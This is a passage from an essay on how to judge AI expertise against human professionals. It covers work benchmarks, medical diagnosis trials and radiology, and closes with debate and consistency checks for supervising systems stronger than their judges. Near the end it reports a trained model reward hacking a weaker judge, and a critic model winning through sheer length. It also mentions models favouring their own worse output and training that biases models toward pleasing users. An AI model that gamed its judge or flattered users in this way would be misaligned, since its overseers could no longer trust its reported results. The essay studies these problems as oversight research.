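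The same arithmetic may help explain why the automation rate rose so fast, since a modest improvement in each step can produce a large improvement in finished projects. If every project had 20 such steps, a rate of 2.5% would correspond to about 83% success on each step, and 15.8% to about 91%. Real projects are messier, because some errors don't matter and others ruin the whole project.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a benchmark with messier starting material. Its 91 tasks come from projects that would last several weeks, and the systems have to work from thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. Fable 5 came first but met all the grading criteria on only 3% of the tasks. No model met even half the criteria on 31 of the tasks. These results are poor, but it is hard to know how poor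 without a human baseline, because plenty of competent consultants would also miss something on a long list of criteria.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined three benchmarks: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. This seems right even for the Remote Labor Index, hard as it is, because a freelancer also has to find clients, agree with them on what they want and cope when they change their minds.

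### One employer's standard

The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

An average of 82% still falls short of success, because an article that is 82% of the way to being publishable can't be published, and an editor has to find out what is wrong with it. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, a researcher had Claude Opus 4.5 analyse some data and write an article about the results. The article looked fine on the surface, but the style and some of the facts were off in so many places that the researcher would rather have started from scratch.

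The two leading models were 17 points apart on Epoch's tasks, although they roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from benchmark results. By Cronbach and Meehl's method, this is evidence against the index as a measure of ability at this kind of work, because models with the same index score should do the work about equally well. Benchmarks may leave out things an employer cares about, or the index may be fine as a general measure and Epoch's tasks happen to suit one of the models. One organisation's work is a small sample, so it would take similar trials at a law firm, a newspaper and an engineering company to tell which explanation is right.

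The result again depended on which humans the AI was compared with. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but not the level Epoch expects of its staff. If Epoch had compared them only with contractors, it could have reported that AI matched professionals on that task.

On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That last weakness is a serious one for long projects, since a system that prefers its own worse version has little reason to go back and change it. (Other AI systems were finding new constructions in mathematics that same autumn. But they were mostly internal models that the laboratories hadn't released, and a proof checker rejects a bad proof however much its author likes it.)

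### Microsoft's diagnostic system in 2025

Medicine has the most detailed comparisons, and they best show how much the results depend on the baseline. In 2025, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025 into a kind of interview. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

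A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and gives out a finding only when somebody asks for it. People often order tests that aren't in the original file. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the result wasn't available, but this revealed that the test wasn't on the path to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent a realistic result that fitted the case. Doctors who checked 508 of its replies flagged only eight as possible problems. A second model graded the final diagnoses, and its grades mostly matched those of doctors who independently graded a sample.

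Microsoft's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. They debate until they agree on the next step.

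With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, the most thorough version of the system was 85.5% accurate. A cheaper version was 80% accurate, with tests that would have cost about $2,400 per patient. The doctors averaged 20%, and their tests would have cost about $2,960 per patient.

The doctors were 21 generalists from the US and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because the cases and their answers are on the internet. This also prevented them from using the sources a doctor would turn to first when she didn't recognise a disease. The doctors couldn't ask a colleague either. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to do as many cases as possible during the study, and they spent about 12 minutes on each.

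Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object to these restrictions, and also say that 21 doctors are too few for broad conclusions. The restrictions seem to be the more serious problem. The 21 doctors produced 764 diagnoses between them, and even the best of them got only 41% right, so more doctors of the same sort under the same conditions would hardly have closed the gap. (The AI's headline score came from all 304 cases, while the doctors saw only the 56 most recent. This didn't favour the AI, which tended to do better on those 56.)

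The journal also picks cases because they are difficult and instructive. Most doctors will never see most of these diseases, and in ordinary practice a generalist would send such a patient to a specialist. As the example of common and rare cases showed, a lead on one mix of patients may not carry over to another.

The test also included no healthy patients, so it couldn't measure false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who see a doctor because they are always tired, 50 have a serious disease. A system names the right disease for 85% of the 50, or about 43 people, but it also gives a serious diagnosis to 20% of the other 950, or 190 people. Fewer than one in five of the people given a serious diagnosis would have the disease it named. A test of only the 50 sick patients would show the 85% accuracy but miss the 190 false alarms.

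### The results of October 2026

Microsoft answered some of these objections in a new version of the study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the researchers also tested doctors who could use textbooks and online references, and added more typical cases from an emergency department.

| Cases | Doctors' conditions | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
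|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 study | No online sources | 20% | 85.5% |
| Journal cases, 2026 study | No references | 22% | 83% |
| Journal cases, 2026 study | Textbooks and online references | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency cases, 2026 study | Working individually | 47% | 80% |

In 2025 the system got more than four times as many cases right as the doctors. It got 2.3 times as many right as doctors who had their books, and 1.7 times as many on emergency cases. The system's score barely changes across these comparisons. The ratio shrinks mostly because the doctors were given better tools and more typical patients.

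A lead of 33 percentage points on emergency cases is smaller than the earlier lead but still very large. In these conditions, the system is clearly better than the generalists at naming the disease.

The comparison left out specialists, both alone and in teams. Nori and colleagues had already asked whether such a system should be compared with a single doctor or with a whole hospital's generalists and specialists. If you live a day's drive from the nearest specialist, generalists are the right baseline, because they are the doctors you can actually see. But outscoring generalists is very weak evidence that the system has a specialist's expertise, just as a neurologist doesn't show that she is good at neurology by beating a family doctor at it.

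It is also unclear how much Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors contributes to the results. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, gives scores for the underlying models alone. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt got 78.9% of the complex cases right. Adding the panel raised that by about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000. With the newer GPT-5.5, the panel raised accuracy from 72% to nearly 87%. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

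For emergency cases at least, any expertise the system has seems to be in the language model, not in the arrangement around it. On the harder cases the arrangement sometimes helps a good deal, which makes sense if part of the difficulty is remembering to doubt your first idea.

### The parts of a doctor's work that the tests leave out

Both studies tested diagnosis through typed questions and answers, so nobody had to notice that a patient was grey in the face or get a frightened teenager to admit what he had taken. This also affects the human baseline, because doctors who are good at reading patients couldn't use that skill, while a language model loses nothing. The studies didn't measure whether anyone chose the right treatment, explained it or found out a month later that it hadn't worked, and they couldn't show whether patients would be better off.

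The Boston study of o1 is closer to practice because its emergency patients were real, but the model worked from their written records. In NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the AI would probably have done less impressively with the records of somebody who had been in hospital for a month, which are long and full of details that no longer matter. Others in the article called for forward-looking trials, in which researchers decide in advance what to measure and then follow new patients.

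Trials with real patients are beginning. Microsoft plans one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will talk to MAI-DxO in addition to their normal care, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of the doctors. According to Сизов, Google published a study in *The Lancet* in October 2026 of its conversational system, AMIE, with real patients and live supervision by doctors. These designs can test conversation as well as diagnosis, but they can't show how patients would fare if the machine were in charge, because doctors still make the decisions. Utah's prescribing pilot gives the machine more control over decisions, but only for acne.

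### Which doctors count as the professionals?

How well AI compares with doctors at diagnosis depends on which doctors it is tested against. Takita and colleagues (2025) combined 83 studies of how accurately generative AI diagnoses patients. On average, the models were right 52% of the time. They did about as well as non-expert doctors, mostly doctors still in training, but expert doctors were more accurate than the models by about 16 percentage points.

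Whether AI seems to have reached the level of doctors depends on which doctors it is compared with. From the same research, you could fairly say that it has if you looked only at the comparison with trainees, or that it is well short of that level if you looked only at the comparison with experts.

The studies predate mid-2024, and most of them used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the 52% is weak evidence about current systems. Grawitch (2026), in *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right*, raises a problem that also applies to newer models, which is that an average over models and cases doesn't tell you how a particular model will do on a case like yours. The models in these studies differed, sometimes by a lot. A trainee's average is less of a problem because a hospital knows roughly what trainees get wrong and puts somebody senior nearby. Knowing that a machine has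 the same average doesn't tell the hospital which mistakes to look for.

Comparing an AI tool with trainees is useful for deciding whether it might help, but to decide whether it is an expert, it has to be compared with experts working as they normally do. Few studies have both used experts and tested them under normal working conditions. GDPval comes closest, but its tasks are short and come with full instructions.

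### Radiology after the prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that neural networks would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. The next year CheXNet, a program built by researchers at Stanford, seemed to support his prediction when it detected signs of pneumonia on 420 chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists.

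Those radiologists had to work without the patients' histories or earlier X-rays, which they would normally have. The larger worry was what such programs had learned. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia on X-rays from different hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray had come from, so it could score well on a mixture of the two partly by recognising the hospital. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from hospitals they hadn't seen in training.

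This is a clear failure of construct validity. The score was supposed to measure the ability to detect pneumonia, but part of it measured the ability to identify which hospital had taken the image. No radiologist would have earned marks that way, so the problem would not have arisen in a test of people.

Better programs followed, and many are in use. Yet Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that US training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. She also cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, deciding which scan a patient needed, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors.

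If the 36% figure is accurate and a program could read every image instantly without needing to be checked, a hospital with 100 radiologists would still need 64 of them to look after the same number of patients. If scans then became cheaper and doctors ordered 60% more of them, the hospital would need slightly more than 100 radiologists.

Hospitals may keep hiring radiologists because of rules about who may sign a report, worries about lawsuits, or a growing number of scans, so the continued demand isn't evidence that the programs read images badly, as people sometimes claim. The case does show that a program can be better than radiologists at finding pneumonia and still be very far from able to do their job. The gap was much wider in 2017 than it is now. CheXNet couldn't discuss a result with a surgeon or suggest a different scan. A language model can at least attempt both, though how well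 it does so would need its own test.

### Which kind of expertise each test measures

A test that represented the whole job could show that an AI can do the work, but we would still have to argue that it has expertise. That is easy to argue if expertise means getting better results, and harder on the other accounts of expertise.

| Comparison | Notion it mainly measures | What else it touches |
|---|---|---|
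| Written exams | True beliefs | Answers to new questions, if the exam is new |
| GDPval | Better results on single tasks | Approval from members of the profession |
| Remote Labor Index | Better results on whole projects | Service to a client |
| Epoch AI's study | Results that meet an employer's standard | Ability to contribute to a group's work |
| Microsoft's studies | Better results at diagnosis | Choosing useful questions and tests |

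None of these tests measures understanding directly. Microsoft's comes closest, because a system has to work out which medical test would distinguish between two possible diseases, and Gogleva and colleagues found that models were often bad at something similar. But a system gets the same score for a diagnosis whether it understood the disease or recognised a pattern. Researchers could change this with little extra work by asking, after each correct answer, what would be different if the patient were pregnant or had only one kidney.

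No test of performance can show whether a skill came from practice, so the florist who gained a surgeon's skill by taking a pill would get full marks on all of them.

The tests also don't measure membership of a community. In GDPval, members of a profession judge a document, but Collins would want to know whether its author could converse with them as a peer. His imitation game would be easy to run with a language model in almost any profession. Only other people can give a system standing, by licensing it or making it answerable to a patient, though they may do so because of its score.

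Being unable to do a job also doesn't prove a lack of expertise. A neurologist who can't use the hospital's computer system and forgets to return phone calls might be unemployable, but her colleagues might still bring her every case they can't solve. A low automation rate shows that an AI system can't yet replace a freelancer, but the system may still know a great deal about architecture and have failed at only one step of a long project.

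## How to judge a system that is better than its judges

All these tests need someone to mark them. Professionals compared the documents in GDPval, and doctors had already diagnosed Microsoft's cases. If a system becomes better than everyone available to mark it, even the best specialist is in much the same position as a patient choosing between two doctors.

### The layperson's problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman considers a modern version of this problem, in which two people who claim to be experts contradict each other and you have no opinion on the subject that you would trust. He asks whether you can still have a good reason to believe one over the other.

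Experts have more evidence to use when they judge one another. Goldman borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea that scientists "calibrate" their colleagues. A scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own beliefs, or she asks other people she has already checked that way. Either way, she starts from her own beliefs.

That goes wrong when the candidate is better than the judge. Suppose a radiologist gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right and marks a system against her own answers. A perfect system would score only 90%, because she would mark it wrong whenever she was wrong herself. An exact copy of the radiologist, mistakes included, would score 100%. (We can't simply let the systems mark themselves either, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.)

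Goldman lists five things a layperson can look at instead: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* replies that philosophers should give up the problem. But people use these signs every day and have started using them on machines.

### Good arguments and fluent ones

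A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. She may still notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He trusts quick, smooth answers less, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

When a person can keep answering a specialist's objections, that is a sign of expertise partly because it is hard to do without knowing the subject. A language model can produce a plausible reply to almost any objection in seconds, whether the answer it is defending is right or wrong, so its fluency should count for much less.

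Does it count for less in practice? Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from an AI model, four right and four wrong, and had to say which were correct. There were five groups of 25 people, who saw different things alongside the answers:

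| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the system's reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. These figures don't really show what the paper concludes, that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Showing a one-sided case raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the increase for wrong answers was only about four in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Showing the case for and against an answer looks best at stopping people from accepting wrong ones, though that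 difference is also small.

The result was clearer when people rated whether an explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the one-sided case helpful 83% of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the answering model's actual reasoning helpful 56.5% of the time.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a paper from November 2026, suggests how displayed reasoning could lead people to defer to a system. It relies on other people's experiments and reports none of its own. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like something that thinks. That alone isn't enough to make people defer, since we wouldn't ask just anyone who can think to calculate a dose. People defer when they also believe that the system is better than they are. The paper therefore says that displayed reasoning doesn't *necessarily*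 increase deference.

Some of the clinical studies it cites fit this account. In one, many participants failed to notice that the explanations given with an AI's output contradicted each other. When an explanation contradicted medical facts, some said "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin disease, experienced doctors resisted an AI's wrong advice better than laypeople did. If knowing the subject protects people, doctors too would be less protected against a system whose answers go beyond what anyone knows.

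Two user studies suggest that people rely on other cues as well. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), trust mostly followed whether people agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), naming sources raised trust more than other explanations did, but only on factual or technical questions.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

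Agreement among ten doctors is better evidence than one doctor's opinion only if the other nine are more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but you learn nothing from a thousand of them that you hadn't already learned from him.

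Imagine that two models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If instead they learned from much of the same text, and whenever one is wrong there is a 60% chance that the other is wrong too, they are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time. When they agree, they are then right only 86% of the time. If one is a copy of the other and always gives the same answer, they are right 80% of the time when they agree, the same as either model alone.

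Asking copies of a model to discuss their answers may not improve them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some copies to start from a false belief. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, and copies in the majority 8%. Minority copies gave up a true starting belief more often than a false one. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

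Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners pass people who have learned what the examiners believe. Eder and Brössel object that the highest credentials go to people who changed other experts' minds with new evidence or a new method. On that view, a system that proves an open conjecture has earned something like a doctorate in that part of mathematics. A model's exam results, unlike a surgeon's, also apply to every identical copy, but perhaps not much to next month's version.

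Goldman illustrates bias with a study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange suggests that AI may have fewer conflicts of interest because it works without social or economic pressure. This is true of the program, but the company that trains it has a product to sell, and training that rewards answers people like can bias a model towards pleasing them. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because a layperson can't discover it by asking other experts. The same problem always arises when millions of people consult one model, because the answers they could compare all come from the same source.

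### What anyone can check later

Goldman argues that laypeople can sometimes check an expert's track record, because some questions that only experts can answer now will be easy for anyone to answer later. In 2001 hardly anyone could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, you can conclude that she knows something you don't, without learning any astronomy.

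How much this helps with machines depends on the domain. Formal proofs are the easiest case, since a proof checker is a much simpler program than the system whose work it checks. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and the checker can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

Judges can check forecasts against what happens, although they may have to wait a long time. A storm's track is known within days, so a hurricane model builds up a record every season. A system that forecasts the climate of 2100 will be obsolete long before anyone can check its forecast.

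In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed finding mistakes before the results are known by looking for answers that can't all be right. For example, a system must be wrong somewhere if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, on positions with no pawns and no castling. Even a beginner can see that rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation of such a position. Yet in about 180 of 200,000 positions, it changed the program's evaluation by more than a quarter of its scale. Letting the program search eight times as many positions made large inconsistencies rarer, but didn't remove them.

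If a system's answers conflict, a consistency check like this shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. Passing the check proves very little, because a system can be consistently wrong.

Advice is harder to judge. A clinical trial can test medical advice, and as with the eclipse, nobody needs to follow the system's reasoning. The trial can show that patients whose doctors used the system recovered more often than patients whose doctors didn't, and doctors already accept some drugs on this sort of evidence. But a trial needs many similar patients and an outcome that everyone can recognise. Bail decisions lack such an outcome when the suspect stays in jail, because nobody can know whether he would have committed another crime. Decisions about research often lack both similar cases and a clear outcome. If a system recommends ten years of funding for one line of work on Alzheimer's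 disease but not for another, specialists can say whether they agree, but this raises the same problem as with the radiologist.

### Can weaker judges supervise stronger systems?

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger system. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right. Since both are equally fluent, fluency shouldn't favour either side, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Debate is usually compared with a single adviser who argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges in earlier experiments were less accurate with one adviser than with a debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. People often chose the wrong answer because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

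Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test with people, using 507 participants across five set-ups. The questions were about little-known developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had two possible answers, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

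This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss, and the people who read debates had more room to improve because they started ten points lower. Several people's pooled votes, weighted by confidence, did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The questions needed facts rather than long reasoning, and no specialists had checked the answers.

Weaker AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges probably knew most of the facts already, so the debaters had little to tell them.

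*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the first critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the paper acknowledges, but the pattern is sensible, since a critic is useful if it gives the judge something to check, such as an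 input that makes the program fail.

Training is a tougher test, because a system in training can learn what fools its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Before long, the answers were getting worse even as the rewards kept rising. Adding a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the answer, kept the judge accurate for much longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when a program checked the answers directly. The critic needed a word limit. Without one, it learned to write at length and won almost every time, even when the solution was correct.

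From the judge's verdicts alone, the training without a critic would have seemed to be going well. Kenton and colleagues knew otherwise because they had the right answers, which they had kept out of the training. Carro's and Elasky's groups also scored their judges against known answers. To use debate on questions that nobody can answer, we would have to assume that it works as it did on the questions we could check.

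*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tries to do without any known answers by using peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict what other models say. Under certain assumptions, honest and informative answers score highest. Models that learned from the same text may again be a problem, because a mistake they all make is also easy to predict.

### When only results are left

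When a system is better than every human judge, it may seem that only its results can show that it is an expert, because anyone who could tell whether its reasoning was good would be about as good as the system.

But recognising a good answer is often much easier than finding one. Mathematicians who had failed for years to settle a conjecture can follow a proof of it. Recognising a bad answer can be easier still, as it was for the amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs. So people can learn a lot about a system better than they are, at least where it gives reasons they can check. Where it doesn't, I would accept a weaker form of the argument, that people can catch some of the system's mistakes without waiting for results but need results to know how often it is right.

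We can't judge a system by its results when there are too few of them. Suppose a system advises a government to spend twenty years on one design of fusion reactor, and the reactor works. That is only one success, nobody built the rival design to compare it with, and the system that gave the advice went out of use years ago.

The natural way to judge a system, testing it on questions we can check and trusting it on the ones we can't, is riskier with machines than with people. For example, the European weather model predicted storm tracks well, but anyone who therefore trusted it on storm strength would have been misled.

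Researchers can narrow the gap by turning judgements into forecasts. They could ask a system which of fifty Alzheimer's experiments now under way will succeed, rather than which line of research is most promising, and mark its answers in two years. A good score would be some reason to listen to its views on funding. It would be weaker evidence that the system can tell which experiments are worth doing, because an experiment can succeed even if its result is unimportant.
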